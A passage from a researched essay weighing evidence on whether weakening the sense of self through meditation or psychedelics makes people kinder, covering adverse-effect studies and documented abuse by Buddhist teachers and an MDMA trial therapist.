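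Someone without emotions could still treat others well out of habit or principle. One participant in Location 4 was a consultant who sat on several boards, so the state did not prevent demanding work with other people. But Martin asked about the sense of self, thinking, emotion, perception and memory, and did not systematically ask how participants treated other people.

### What other people noticed

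Martin's most useful observation for judging kindness is that participants changed little outwardly. They generally kept their mannerisms, hobbies and political views, and those who had not been environmentalists before usually did not become environmentalists. Many worried about explaining their transformation at work, then found that nobody had noticed. Families and friends seldom noticed much either, except when someone who had been depressed became visibly happier.

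Participants in Locations 1 and 2 could still swear and make rude gestures at a driver who cut them off, but they felt calm again within 2 to 90 seconds. This quick recovery benefits them, but they treat the other driver the same way as before. Some participants left situations that disturbed their inner peace, including marriages. Leaving may have been the right decision, but their peace of mind alone does not show whether it was good for their spouses.

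Many participants were also dogmatic. They were so sure they had reached a deeper reality that they dismissed people who described awakening differently. One Theravada Buddhist teacher insisted that a participant who reported no emotions was stuck in a temporary meditative state. He reconsidered after meeting the man and seeing one of his own advanced students enter the same condition, and he later experienced it himself. Dogmatism was most common among people who had experienced only one location or whose group officially approved a particular one.

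Other people's accounts matter because participants can miss signs of their own stress. A retired doctor in Location 2 had lost his father and sister in the same week and was having serious trouble with one of his children. Over dinner, he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful. His girlfriend separately told a second researcher that he was sleeping badly, had lost his appetite, was noticeably tense and was in a different mood from usual. He had noticed none of this, despite his medical training. Martin found the same mismatch in the two other participants he followed up because their lives had become stressful.

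Participants also underestimated themselves. Those near Location 4 often said that their memory for their own lives had become poor, yet they usually answered questions about their past well. They did forget appointments, and covered their homes with reminder lists. A man who cannot tell that he is tense may also be wrong when he says he has become more patient with his girlfriend.

Martin's method limits what these findings can show. He selected people based on what they said about themselves, then asked them to recommend others, who probably had similar ideas. He interviewed no comparison group. He adopted each person's vocabulary during the interviews and developed his categories as he went, so his expectations could have shaped both the questions and the groupings. He had also known the doctor for more than 20 years. The claim that friends and colleagues noticed little comes mainly from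 the participants themselves.

Martin also has a stake in how people see the state. Life Itself, which interviewed him for its podcast, describes him as a serial entrepreneur who has developed protocols to help people reach it. His reports of dogmatism and unnoticed stress are therefore more credible, since they make the state less appealing.

### Experiments with expert meditators

Experiments on long-term meditators avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, Lutz and colleagues (2008) played emotional sounds to expert and novice meditators in a brain scanner. During compassion meditation, sounds of distress produced a stronger response in the experts' insula than in the novices'. The insula is a brain region associated with feeling pain and empathizing with other people's pain. The experts may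 have been more moved by suffering, but the scan could not show whether they would have acted to relieve it.

*Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims in response to fairness violations* (McCall, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2014) came closer to measuring conduct. In games played for money, long-term meditators were less angry and less punitive than a comparison group when other players treated them unfairly. They were also more inclined to compensate victims of unfairness. This is some of the best behavioural evidence in favour of long practice. But these meditators had spent years cultivating compassion, so their generosity may not have come from a weaker sense of self. Matthieu Ricard, a co-author, had already argued that selflessness and compassion go together.

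Schweitzer, Trautwein and colleagues (2024), in *Meditation-Induced Self-Boundary Flexibility and Prosociality*, directly tested the role of the self. They studied 44 meditators from an Israeli Buddhist organisation and 52 people of similar age who had never meditated. The meditators averaged about 3,800 hours of practice, but the least experienced had 115 hours, equivalent to 20 minutes a day for about a year.

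The meditators spent three weeks learning to dissolve the feeling of a boundary between themselves and the world. In a brain scanner, they then switched every minute between dissolving the boundary and maintaining it. The researchers measured how much the meditators' brain activity changed, and used interviews to rate how deeply each of them had dissolved the boundary. Months later, the meditators took several of the same social tests as the comparison group.

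The meditators recognised emotions in faces faster than non-meditators (2.2 seconds compared with 2.5), though not significantly more accurately. They also showed less bias in favour of their own group in a test of how quickly people paired Arab and Jewish names with good and bad words, with an average score of 17 compared with 27 (*d* = 0.55). But after watching videos of people in distress, they did not report significantly more compassion (7.5 out of 10, compared with 7.2) or empathy. None of these tests required participants to help anyone.

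The researchers had predicted that the meditators who were best at dissolving the boundary would also be the most prosocial, but no test supported this. The only clear association went the other way. Meditators whose brain activity changed more were worse at recognising negative emotions such as fear and sadness (*r* = −0.49). Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that these meditators felt less threatened by others, but they may instead have been more likely to miss someone's distress, as people on LSD were in Dolder's experiment. The association may also be due to chance. The researchers tested about ten correlations, and chance alone would produce at least one that strong about 5% of the time.

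Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that flexible self-boundaries probably do not explain why meditators are more prosocial. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit because only 33 people completed both brain scans, fewer than the planned 42.

The study is relevant to proposals for applying contemplative ideas to AI. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes building AI systems around principles such as non-duality, the insight that self and world are not fundamentally separate. It links non-dual awareness in humans to spontaneous prosocial attitudes, but cites Schweitzer and colleagues' study as contrary evidence and acknowledges in a footnote that there is little direct evidence of prosocial outcomes after non-dual insight. Its supporting sources include the meta-analyses by Kreplin and Luberto, which combined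 trials of meditation in general.

A defender of the proposal could reply that Schweitzer and colleagues measured the wrong thing. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a temporary loss of bodily boundaries from non-dual insight, which is supposed to persist during ordinary life. On that view, someone could have the skill of dissolving a boundary for one minute in a scanner without having the insight. The distinction is fair, but accepting it leaves the proposal with even less direct evidence.

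### Training and the people who choose it

Self-selection is an even bigger problem in studies of experts than in studies of beginners, because many people quit before becoming experts. Suppose 100 people take up meditation, half patient and half irritable, and meditation changes none of them. If 20 of the patient people and 5 of the irritable ones are still practising ten years later, 80% of the experts will be patient, compared with 50% of the beginners. Comparing the two groups would show a large difference that meditation had not caused.

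Comparing meditators with different amounts of practice does not solve this, because those with 20,000 hours have had the most chances to quit and did not. Schweitzer and colleagues checked that their groups were similar in age and sex, but Israelis who join a Buddhist meditation group may have been less prejudiced against Arabs before they joined. Only the meditators received the three weeks of boundary training, so the groups also differed in preparation.

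Selection can also hide a benefit. A man who starts meditating because he keeps losing his temper may become much gentler and still be no gentler than his neighbours. Unfavourable results are uncertain too. The Tibetan study does not show that monastic life made anyone more selfish or afraid, because the monastics differed from American internet users in wealth, schooling, language and much else.

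In *Intensive Meditation Training Influences Emotional Responses to Suffering*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 60 people to a waiting list or a three-month retreat that trained attention and compassion. Afterwards, retreat participants were more likely than the waiting group to look sad while watching films of human suffering, and they showed fewer signs of anger, contempt or disgust. However, the waiting group did no alternative programme, and participants could not help the people in the films.

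To study longer training, researchers could test novices when they arrive at a monastery and again every few years, even if they leave. They could also follow the novices' siblings who never joined, and ask the people who live with each participant how he or she behaves.

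## Psychological harm after meditation and psychedelic use

Some people become frightened, numb or withdrawn when their sense of self weakens. This matters most to them, but it also affects how they treat others, because someone who feels nothing or cannot get out of bed struggles to help anyone.

Buddhist writers described such problems long before psychologists did. Zen teachers wrote about a prolonged illness called Zen sickness, and the *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, a classic Mahāyāna text, lists fifty deceptive experiences that meditators may have. Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) note in *The varieties of contemplative experience* that the sutra warns particularly about pleasant experiences, because they can convince meditators that they have made progress and lead them to think and act badly.

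### Interviews with meditators in difficulty

Lindahl and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators who had had challenging or distressing experiences that they linked to meditation. Twenty came from each of the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions. By the time of the interview, 60% taught meditation and 43% had practised for more than 10,000 hours. The researchers excluded people whose symptoms had another sufficient explanation, such as an illness. They also interviewed 32 teachers and clinicians, mostly about problems they had seen in students or patients.

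The most common experience was fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia (82%), though 75% also reported positive emotions such as bliss. Three-quarters described some change in their sense of self. About half (53%) felt a change in the boundary between themselves and other people or the world. A quarter lost the feeling that they were performing their own actions, sometimes while speaking. A quarter lost a more basic sense of self, to the point of feeling that they no longer existed or that other people might not be able to see them.

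The symptoms lasted one to three years for the typical participant. Most (73%) had moderate or severe impairment in at least one area of life, 17% became suicidal, and 17% needed hospital treatment.

Lindahl and colleagues chose these participants because they had run into difficulty, so the percentages don't measure how often meditation causes problems, but they are better evidence that it sometimes does. About 60% of participants said their problems eased when they meditated less, and a similar share said the problems came back when they resumed. Doctors look for the same pattern when they suspect a drug is causing a side effect, although here the evidence comes from participants' memories.

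### Why estimates of harm differ

*Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies* (Farias, Maraldi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 83 studies and estimated that 8.3% of meditators had an adverse event. The rate was 3.7% in experiments and 33.2% in observational studies, which were mostly surveys. Researchers running clinical trials must report deaths, hospital admissions and other serious events, but do not have to report milder distress, and many never ask about it. The review also defined harm very broadly, counting neck strain and an increase in false memories as well as suicide attempts.

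The psychologist Willoughby Britton, who also worked on Lindahl's study, tracked harm more carefully in 96 people taking an eight-week mindfulness course. Most were middle-aged women who wanted help with anxiety, depression or stress. After the course, an interviewer who had no connection with it asked each of them about 44 specific experiences. *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs* gives several rates for the same people:

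| What counts as harm | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Any side effect, pleasant or unpleasant | 83% |
| An unpleasant effect | 58% |
| An effect that made everyday functioning worse | 37% |
| A lasting bad effect | 6–14% |

The lowest figure, 6%, is for impaired functioning that lasted more than a month. Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* (2021) reports that this is similar to the rate for other psychological treatments. Britton's team also asked one open question about unpleasant or challenging experiences, but the answers underestimated the true rate by 70%. Participants may be ashamed of a bad reaction or reluctant to disappoint a teacher. A course leader who asks the whole class whether anyone had trouble that week will probably hear about even fewer of these experiences.

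Surveys of the general population can include people who tried meditation and gave it up. *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (Goldberg, Lam and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 434 American adults who had meditated at least once. When asked a general question about bad effects, 32.3% reported one, but 50% reported at least one when given a list of specific effects. Only 10.6% said that meditation had impaired their functioning, and 1.2%, or about five people, said the impairment had lasted a month or more.

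The newest population survey, led by Nicholas Van Dam of the University of Melbourne, had similar results. It gave 886 American adults a 30-item checklist, because people do not always know whether an experience counts as adverse. According to Scimex's *Greater awareness on risks and benefits of meditation needed*, 58.4% reported an adverse effect and 9.1% impaired functioning. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?* reports that roughly 30% had effects they found challenging or distressing. Nearly everyone (96%) reported an unusual experience, such as bliss or losing the boundary between self and other. The researchers counted these separately from adverse effects, so they did not treat a loss of self as harmful in itself.

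Surveys of people who still meditate tend to give lower figures. In *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, 22% of 1,370 regular meditators reported a particularly unpleasant experience, and 13% reported experiences that the researchers classed as adverse. That sample would exclude anyone who had stopped because meditation upset them.

These estimates are compatible when compared using the same definition. About half of people who try meditation notice some unpleasant effect, and about one in ten find it harder to function, usually for a short time. Lasting impairment seems to affect about one in a hundred people in the general population. It was more common in Britton's study, perhaps because her participants were already struggling and the interviewer asked thorough questions.

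### Whether meditation causes the harm

Harvard Gazette's *Meditation provides calming solace — except when it doesn’t* (2025) quotes the researcher Matthew Sacchet, who saw evidence of "an epidemic of subsequent suffering" after meditation-related altered states. In his survey of more than 3,000 people, 13% reported moderate or greater suffering from such experiences. But the survey had no comparison group, so "epidemic" is too strong a word. Anxious people have periods of distress whether or not they meditate, and those who meditate may wrongly attribute their distress to meditation.

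In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave distressed American adults a four-week course on a meditation app. Of the 396 who answered the final questions, 10.1% reported distressing experiences that they attributed to meditation. The rate was not significantly different among people who had skipped the guided meditations, so the researchers suggested that meditation had not caused the experiences.

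This evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Only 47 people had done no guided meditation or just a five-minute introduction. At a rate of 10%, about five of them would have reported distress, so the comparison could detect only a very large difference. They had also chosen not to continue, and some may have stopped because the introduction upset them.

*Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* (Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, gives much clearer evidence about very short sessions. It assigned 5,049 British and American adults to either follow a meditation recording or use the internet as usual for five or ten minutes. About 4% reported a distressing experience, and the odds were almost the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.47). The meditators were less likely to finish in a noticeably worse mood.

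A ten-minute recorded meditation, however, will seldom dissolve anyone's sense of self. Among Lindahl's participants, 72% first had problems during or just after a retreat, and 41% were meditating for ten or more hours a day at the time. Lindahl and colleagues also describe a 1992 study of an intensive retreat in which 63% of the meditators reported at least one adverse effect and one meditator needed hospital treatment for psychosis. Retreats often also involve silence and isolation, so meditation may not be the only cause. A randomised retreat trial like Rosenberg's could settle much of the dispute if researchers asked the retreat and waiting groups the same detailed questions about harm.

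### Lasting difficulties after psychedelics

Evans, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs*, studied 608 people whose problems had continued after taking psychedelics. *Psychedelic iatrogenic structural dissociation*, a later paper on the risk of dissociation, summarises the results. Emotional difficulties were the most common (76%), followed by problems with self-perception (58%) and thinking (52%). Half had difficulties with their understanding of reality. Many had significant problems for one to three years, and some for longer.

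As in Lindahl's study, these figures do not show how common such problems are. *Difficulties following naturalistic psychedelic use and associations with adverse childhood experiences* is more useful for that because it surveyed 3,168 American adults who had ever used psychedelics. Most (87.9%) reported no difficulties. Difficulties lasted more than a day for 6.4% and more than a year for 1.3%. Among people whose problems outlasted the trip, 23% felt socially disconnected, which is one or two in every hundred users.

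Robinson, Luke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,476 people online in several languages for *Extended difficulties after psychedelic experiences*. The most common lasting difficulties were existential struggle (36.6%), depression (34%) and derealisation, a feeling that the world is unreal (29.4%). Participants rated existential struggle the most severe.

People who had a difficult childhood seem to be at greater risk. In the American survey, those who reported four or more kinds of childhood adversity had nearly three times the odds of difficulties after psychedelics, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. In the study by Evans and colleagues, 40% thought an early trauma had contributed to their problems. Goldberg and colleagues also found more adverse effects of meditation among people with a history of childhood adversity. But such people are more likely to be distressed anyway,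 so the drug or the meditation may not have caused all their difficulties.

All three surveys mainly concern unsupervised use. Most people in the study by Evans and colleagues had taken the drug alone or with friends or partners, and Robinson and colleagues list lack of guidance as a risk. Clinical trials usually exclude people with a history of psychosis, control the dose and keep trained staff in the room.

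Trial participants can still have a terrible few hours. In the 2006 Johns Hopkins trial, 11 of the 36 volunteers reported strong or extreme fear at some point during the psilocybin session, but two months later none said the experience had reduced their well-being. Rucker's London trial recorded no serious adverse events. These results are encouraging, but the trials were small. If 1.3% of people had problems lasting more than a year, a trial that gave psilocybin to about 60 people could easily include none of them. Supervision protects people only if the supervisor is trustworthy, and some guides have abused their clients.

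### Depersonalisation and ego dissolution

Depersonalisation is a feeling of detachment from one's own thoughts, emotions, body or actions, as if one were watching oneself from outside. It often occurs with derealisation. People who experience depersonalisation usually know that the feeling is not literally true, which distinguishes depersonalisation from psychosis. Brief episodes are common when people are exhausted or frightened, but psychiatrists diagnose a disorder if the feeling persists or recurs and causes significant distress or impairment. Lindahl and colleagues note that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes cases that followed meditation.

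Depersonalisation resembles ego dissolution, since both involve a weaker sense of being a self. They typically differ in the following ways:

| | Depersonalisation | Ego dissolution |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Detached, numb or robotic | United with the world or without a self; blissful or terrifying |
| Control | Usually starts uninvited and is hard to stop | Often follows a deliberate choice to take a drug or meditate, though a drug user cannot stop it at will |
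| Duration | From minutes to years | Usually minutes or hours |
| Interpretation | A sign that something is wrong | Often an insight or a spiritual event |

The difference in feeling may matter most for prosocial behaviour. A person who feels united with everyone has at least some reason to care about them, whereas a person who feels cut off from everyone, including himself, does not. This fits the contrast Lynn and colleagues found between Ego-Loss and Unity.

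The same experience can also be welcome or distressing, depending on the person and the situation. Lindahl's participants reacted to changes in the boundaries of their sense of self with anything from curiosity or joy to terror. Some had changes in perception, thinking or emotion that caused no trouble on retreat but made it hard to function at work or with their families. For example, someone who no longer feels that he chooses his own words may find this fascinating on retreat but alarming at work.

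*Progress or Pathology?*, which draws on the same interviews, examines how Buddhist teachers and meditators decide whether an experience is a sign of progress or a problem. Some teachers treat certain difficulties as a stage that further practice will resolve. That advice may be right for one student and harmful for another, because Britton's study suggests that interpreting dissociation favourably does not make it safe. Her participants did not always find emotional disconnection unpleasant, and it could be a relief for someone with severe anxiety, but it tended to predict more serious and longer-lasting impairment. Britton concluded that accepting whatever one experiences, as meditators often learn to do, does not work for dissociation.

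### Effects on other people

Emotional numbness is probably the most direct threat to compassion. In Lindahl's study, 17% of participants reported flatter emotions or detachment, and some had no emotions at all. Some of Martin's interviewees regarded a similar loss as an improvement, but their families may have disagreed. Suppose a mother comes home from a retreat feeling peaceful, and her son tells her that other children have been bullying him. If she feels nothing, she may comfort him out of habit, or she may tell him it will pass. Either way, she would report inner peace on a questionnaire.

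Another 18% lost interest in things they used to enjoy or lost the motivation to pursue goals. This resembles the indifference that Harris thought could follow from Śāntideva's argument. But loss of interest is also a common symptom of depression, which 57% of the participants reported in some form, so a changed view of the self may not have been the cause.

Half of the participants had difficulties in their social lives and 42% at work, while only 7% became more sociable. Thirty percent experienced rage, anger or aggression, some of them for a long period. Changes in empathy or in closeness to others were reported by 32%, who often shared other people's emotions more strongly. Two people developed obsessive worries about behaving ethically, mainly in monasteries with strict rules. The percentages alone cannot show whether the people whose sense of self weakened were also the ones who withdrew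 or became angry.

These results count against the idea that losing the sense of self is enough to make people kind, because some people who lost it became less able to look after others. They are not evidence of malevolence. A man who stops answering his friends' messages because he feels unreal does not therefore wish them harm, and he may be ashamed of neglecting them. Most of these studies asked people about their own suffering and how well they coped with ordinary life, and did not test whether they were willing to help anyone.

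Grandiosity can be more dangerous to other people because it makes a person energetic and certain they are right. Nearly half of Lindahl's participants (47%) reported delusional, irrational or paranormal beliefs. This category includes beliefs that merely worried a teacher or relative, so far fewer than half may have had grandiose ideas. Beliefs that passed quickly usually did little damage, but lasting beliefs that made a person lose touch with reality tended to disrupt their relationships and daily life.

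A later analysis of these beliefs is titled *I was trying to save the world*. Someone who believes he is doing that may feel more love for humanity than ever before and score very highly on a compassion questionnaire. He may also spend all his family's savings on his mission and dismiss his wife's objections as a sign that she has not yet woken up.

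## Abuse by spiritual teachers and psychedelic guides

Many students of contemplative traditions believe that awakening guarantees good conduct. A single awakened teacher who exploited someone would disprove this. Nobody can measure awakening directly, so the best available test is the conduct of teachers endorsed by recognised masters.

The evidence against such teachers varies in strength. A finding by an independent investigator who has interviewed witnesses is strong evidence, though it usually means that the events more likely than not took place, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. An admission by a teacher or his organisation is also strong evidence, because neither has much reason to invent misconduct. An accusation that nobody has investigated is weaker. For example, Willamette Week's *A Buddhist Leader in Portland Is on Leave* (2026) reports a former student's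 allegation that the leader of Maitripa College used his position for years to obtain sex from her.

### Sogyal Rinpoche and Rigpa

Sogyal Lakar, known as Sogyal Rinpoche, was a Tibetan lama who founded Rigpa, an international Buddhist organisation. Rigpa presented him as the reincarnation of a famous 19th-century master. He was a friend of the Dalai Lama and wrote a bestseller, *The Tibetan Book of Living and Dying* (Sandomir, 2019, *Sogyal Rinpoche Dies; Tibetan Buddhist Lama Felled by Abuse Accusations*). In 2008 the Dalai Lama inaugurated the temple at Lerab Ling, Rigpa's retreat centre in France. This gave students a good reason to trust Sogyal, though it did not certify him as awakened.

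In July 2017, eight former students accused Sogyal of decades of abuse. Rigpa's British and American branches hired the law firm Lewis Silkin to investigate. The resulting *Report to the Boards of Trustees of Rigpa Fellowship UK* (Baxter, 2018) drew on evidence from 22 witnesses, 13 of whom said Sogyal had hit them. The witnesses included senior students who still held influential positions in Rigpa. One attendant described more than 200 beatings between 2006 and 2010.

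| Allegation | Baxter's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Repeated violence against close attendants | Upheld |
| Using his position to coerce young women into sex | Upheld |
| Offering attendants to other lamas for sex | Upheld |
| Sexual relationships with girls under 16 | Not upheld; insufficient proof |
| Demanding money from students to pay for his lifestyle | No evidence of demands, but the use of donations needed further investigation |
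| Nobody in Rigpa held him to account | Upheld |

Sogyal had cancer and did not give an interview. He wrote that he had never knowingly set out to harm anyone, and he apologised to anyone he had hurt, but he neither admitted nor denied the specific accusations. Baxter did not treat Sogyal's silence as an admission.

Sogyal's students had learned to see his violence as teaching. Several described "crazy wisdom", the use of unconventional methods to expose a student's ego. Many also believed in *samaya*, a bond with their teacher that they understood to forbid any criticism of him. Breaking it could supposedly make their families ill and send them to the worst hell. In August 2016 Sogyal punched a nun in the stomach in the temple at Lerab Ling, in front of several hundred people, and nobody protested. The nun later called it a "soft punch" and said she had cried for another reason. Baxter noticed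 that senior students described their own experiences in strikingly similar words, and suspected a party line.

Much of the violence was clearly not part of a teaching, even if some of it was. Baxter found that Sogyal often hit attendants after arguing with one of his girlfriends, and concluded that he was venting his frustration.

Senior people in Rigpa had heard warnings for 25 years. In 1992 a trustee resigned and wrote to Sogyal about women who had complained of abusive sexual relationships with him, sending a copy to the Dalai Lama. Two years later the former trustee read an 18-page account to senior students. Another former trustee recalled that one of the students asked in response whether any of the information was "out there anywhere".

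The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2020) acknowledges that the British regulator had also received allegations in 1994 and appears to have accepted the trustees' assurances. The later inquiry found that Sogyal had abused students and that senior people had known about at least some of the abuse and had not stopped it. The Commission barred one former trustee from running charities for eight years and another permanently.

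Sogyal retired in August 2017 and died two years later. Rigpa (2018) promised to act on Baxter's recommendations, and Rigpa UK's *Safeguarding & Governance Report* states that its current trustees accept her findings.

### Shambhala

Chögyam Trungpa, the Tibetan teacher who founded Shambhala, warned students against using spiritual techniques to strengthen their egocentricity. He drank heavily and openly slept with students. *Encountering the Shadow in Buddhist America* (Butler, 1990) quotes one student who found this very upsetting but also thought Trungpa was the most compassionate person he had ever known.

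In 1976 Trungpa named an American student, Thomas Rich, better known as Ösel Tendzin, as his successor, with the title of Vajra Regent. Tendzin took over when Trungpa died in 1987. In December 1988 the organisation's administrators told members that Tendzin had been infected with HIV for nearly three years. Board members admitted that, except for a few months of celibacy, he had had unprotected sex with many people during that time without telling them he was infected. A young man had caught the virus from him, and a woman who later slept with the young man was also infected. According to Butler, two board members had known about Tendzin's infection for more than two years, and Trungpa had known before he died.

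Tendzin reportedly told a community meeting that he had thought he had "some extraordinary means of protection". He indirectly acknowledged breaking Buddhist vows but did not accept responsibility for infecting anyone. No independent investigator examined the case. However, Shambhala's own history, *Our Story*, also states that he continued to have sex with students after his diagnosis, so this central fact is well established.

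The board asked Tendzin to step down. The Chronicle Project's *Letters of The Current Situation* records that he refused because he thought stepping down would violate an oath to Trungpa. In October 1989 Dilgo Khyentse, the head of the Nyingma school of Tibetan Buddhism, told students who struggled to follow Tendzin that they needed to do so. Four months later, after learning more, he urged Tendzin to go into strict retreat. Tendzin died in August 1990.

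Trungpa's son, now known as Sakyong Mipham, became the next leader with the support of Dilgo Khyentse and another senior lama. In 1995 Penor Rinpoche, by then the head of the Nyingma school, recognised him as the reincarnation of a great 19th-century teacher. In 2018 several women accused him of sexual misconduct, and Shambhala hired a Canadian law firm, Wickwire Holm, to investigate.

Shambhala (2019) published an investigation in which Selina Bath found that Sakyong Mipham had committed sexual misconduct at a party in 2011, when he drunkenly kissed and groped a student without her consent. He admitted kissing her. The student had learned to see him as a perfect being, and recalled wondering whether this was some kind of test.

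In a second case, Bath found that he had more likely than not tried to have sex with a student, which she considered clergy misconduct. She did not find that he had sexually assaulted the student. She also found no evidence for a claim that he had sex with teenagers at a retreat centre, and did not substantiate a claim that he had tried to force the student to have sex with other men. He declined an interview about this case and denied the sexual allegations in a sworn statement.

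Sakyong Mipham apologised and stopped teaching, but by January 2020 he had announced that he wanted to resume. Chödrön (2020), a Buddhist nun and author, called this "unkind, unskillful and unwise" in a letter resigning as a senior Shambhala teacher. Shambhala has been legally independent of him since 2022, and he teaches through his own organisation.

### Joshu Sasaki

Joshu Sasaki was a Japanese Rinzai Zen teacher who moved to Los Angeles in 1962. The Rinzai school had authorised him to teach, and he attracted many students, including the singer Leonard Cohen. In an essay on thezensite, Stuart Lachs writes that Sasaki's reputation grew for decades because he seemed pure while scandals damaged other Zen teachers.

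In November 2012, when Sasaki was 105, a former monk publicly accused him of repeatedly groping women during private interviews and pressuring students into sex for as long as he had taught in America (Martin, 2012, *Everybody Knows*). An independent council of Zen teachers then interviewed 25 current or former students, according to a newspaper article preserved by News Sniffer. The council concluded that Sasaki had committed sexual assaults and tried to explain them to students as part of his teaching. Tebbe, in *Joshu Sasaki and the Challenge of Sex Scandals in the Zen Community*, adds that the encounters often began in *sanzen*, the private meeting between teacher and student that is central to Rinzai training.

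In January 2013, Sasaki's senior priests wrote in an open letter that they could not deny the accusations (*Rinzai-ji oshos' open letter regarding Sasaki roshi responds to sexual misconduct allegations*, Lion's Roar, 2013). Because the priests were his own disciples, their admission is strong evidence of a general pattern, although no court examined the individual accounts.

Sasaki's students had known about the problem for years. Lesage (2012), another former monk, remembered that some monks began telling every new female student that Sasaki might grope her. The warning gave women some protection but left Sasaki free to continue. Stücky (2013), himself a Zen abbot, observed in *Sexual Misconduct by Zen Teachers* that students find it very difficult to discipline their own teacher. Sasaki had stopped teaching by the time his priests made their admission, and he died in 2014.

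### Zen masters and Japanese militarism

Some recognised masters have publicly supported harm on a much larger scale. In *Zen at War* (1997), the Zen priest and historian Brian Victoria documented how Japanese Zen leaders supported their country's wars in the first half of the 20th century. Harada Daiun Sōgaku, one of the most respected masters of the time, wrote in 1939 that marching and shooting on command expressed the highest wisdom of enlightenment. His student Yasutani Hakuun, who later trained several founders of American Zen, published militarist and antisemitic views during the Second World War.

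Some writers used the idea of no-self to make killing seem unimportant. The 17th-century Zen master Takuan told a swordsman that the sword, the man holding it and the man about to die were all empty. D. T. Suzuki, who did much to popularise Zen in the West, quoted this passage approvingly in his writing on swordsmanship. The reasoning begins much like Śāntideva's argument but ends in indifference, as Harris feared such reasoning might.

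Victoria's critics accept that many Zen leaders supported the wars, but dispute his treatment of particular people. Kemmyō Taira Satō, who had worked with Suzuki, argued that Victoria quoted him selectively and that Suzuki's letters show he opposed the war with the United States. Muhō Noelke, a former abbot of the temple Antaiji, argued that Victoria mistranslated remarks by Sawaki Kōdō, an earlier abbot there, and took them out of context.

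These replies may clear Suzuki, and perhaps Sawaki, of the worst charges, but not Harada or Yasutani. The Sōtō school of Zen apologised in 1992 for its part in the wars, and Myōshin-ji, the largest branch of Rinzai, did so in 2001. Most Japanese institutions supported the wars, so Zen training probably did not cause these men's opinions. But it did not prevent them either, although it should have if awakening guarantees good judgement about killing.

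### A therapist couple in an MDMA trial

Psychedelic guides can have as much power over a client as a guru has over a student, at least for a few hours. The best-documented case of misconduct in a modern trial happened in Canada in 2015, in a study of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder. MAPS, the organisation founded by Rick Doblin, sponsored the study. Videos of the sessions show two therapists, a married couple, lying beside a distressed participant, cuddling her and holding her down.

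The male therapist began having sex with the woman after the drug sessions, while she was still enrolled in the trial. She accused him of sexual assault, and he said in a court filing that the sex was consensual. MAPS announced in 2019 that the couple had seriously violated its ethical standards. In 2024 the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers that used data from the site.

A therapist's sexual relationship with a patient is a serious breach of professional ethics, regardless of the claims in the court filing. Baxter's distinction between consent and submission is useful here too. A patient may have told her therapist about the worst events of her life and may believe that only he can finish the treatment, so she has a lot to lose by refusing him.

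The drug can increase this dependence. Carhart-Harris and his colleagues found in a small 2015 experiment that LSD made volunteers more suggestible. MDMA makes people feel closer to whoever is with them. In the game described by King's College London, it increased cooperation only with trustworthy partners, but this may not protect patients, who normally assume that their therapist is trustworthy. A patient on MDMA also cannot easily leave or change what kinds of touch she has agreed to.

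These therapists' case shows that a drug that makes someone more open and loving can also make that person easier to exploit. Research on whether psychedelics make people kinder rarely measures this risk. The case does not test the guarantee, because nobody had declared the therapists awakened.

### Why the abuse happened and continued

The best-supported explanation for the abuse is power without accountability. Baxter asked a senior member of Rigpa whether a student sexually assaulted by a guru could ever go to the police, and the answer was "I don't know". Butler argues that in Tibet, monastic vows and a watchful community had restricted lamas like Trungpa, whereas his American students gave him the same devotion without those limits. *Dalai Lama denounces ethical misconduct by Buddhist teachers* (Littlefair, 2017) reports that the Dalai Lama, by contrast, blamed the influence of old Tibet's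 feudal system for misconduct in monasteries. The two accounts disagree about old Tibet, but both imply that a teacher needs someone who can stop him.

Lack of accountability explains how abuse can last for decades, but not why some powerful teachers abuse students and others do not. Perhaps charismatic, self-important people are more likely to become teachers. Vonk and Visser's work on spiritual superiority makes this plausible. This explanation may fit Trungpa and Sogyal, but it fits Sakyong Mipham less well, since he inherited his position. Researchers would need to compare the personalities of abusive and non-abusive teachers to test it.

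Doctrines such as crazy wisdom mostly explain the behaviour of victims and bystanders. A student who believes her teacher is perfect has to look for a hidden lesson when he gropes her. One of Trungpa's admirers, writing in The Sun Magazine, compared him to a thunderstorm, which people can understand only by standing in it. On that view, every outside critic must be wrong. Doctrine can also mislead the teacher, as Tendzin's belief that he was specially protected suggests. But Sasaki's students kept quiet for decades without the Tibetan teaching on samaya, so a community does not need that doctrine to protect an abuser.

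Another explanation is that these men had real insight into the self but had not developed ethically to the same degree. Buddhist traditions train ethics separately from insight, and most of Martin's interviewees behaved much as they had before their sense of self changed. But an abuser with real insight may look exactly like one who has only learned to talk about it. Butterfield, a student of Tendzin's, remembered him describing "ordinary mind", a translation of a Tibetan term that Butterfield explains as "mind without ego". The conversation shows that Tendzin knew the vocabulary, but not that he had experienced the state.

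### The reply that abusers were never awakened

People who believe that awakening guarantees ethical conduct often reply that abusive teachers cannot have been awakened. This can be reasonable, since a surgeon with a forged medical degree who harms a patient does not show that medical school is useless. The Dalai Lama similarly said in 2017 that abusive teachers do not follow Buddhist teachings.

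The comparison works because people can check a medical degree without knowing how the operation went. To defend the guarantee in the same way, a tradition would have to say in advance how to recognise awakening by signs other than good behaviour. These might be a set number of years of practice, a score on a questionnaire about the sense of self, or approval by certain masters. Researchers could then check whether people who met the standard ever abused anyone.

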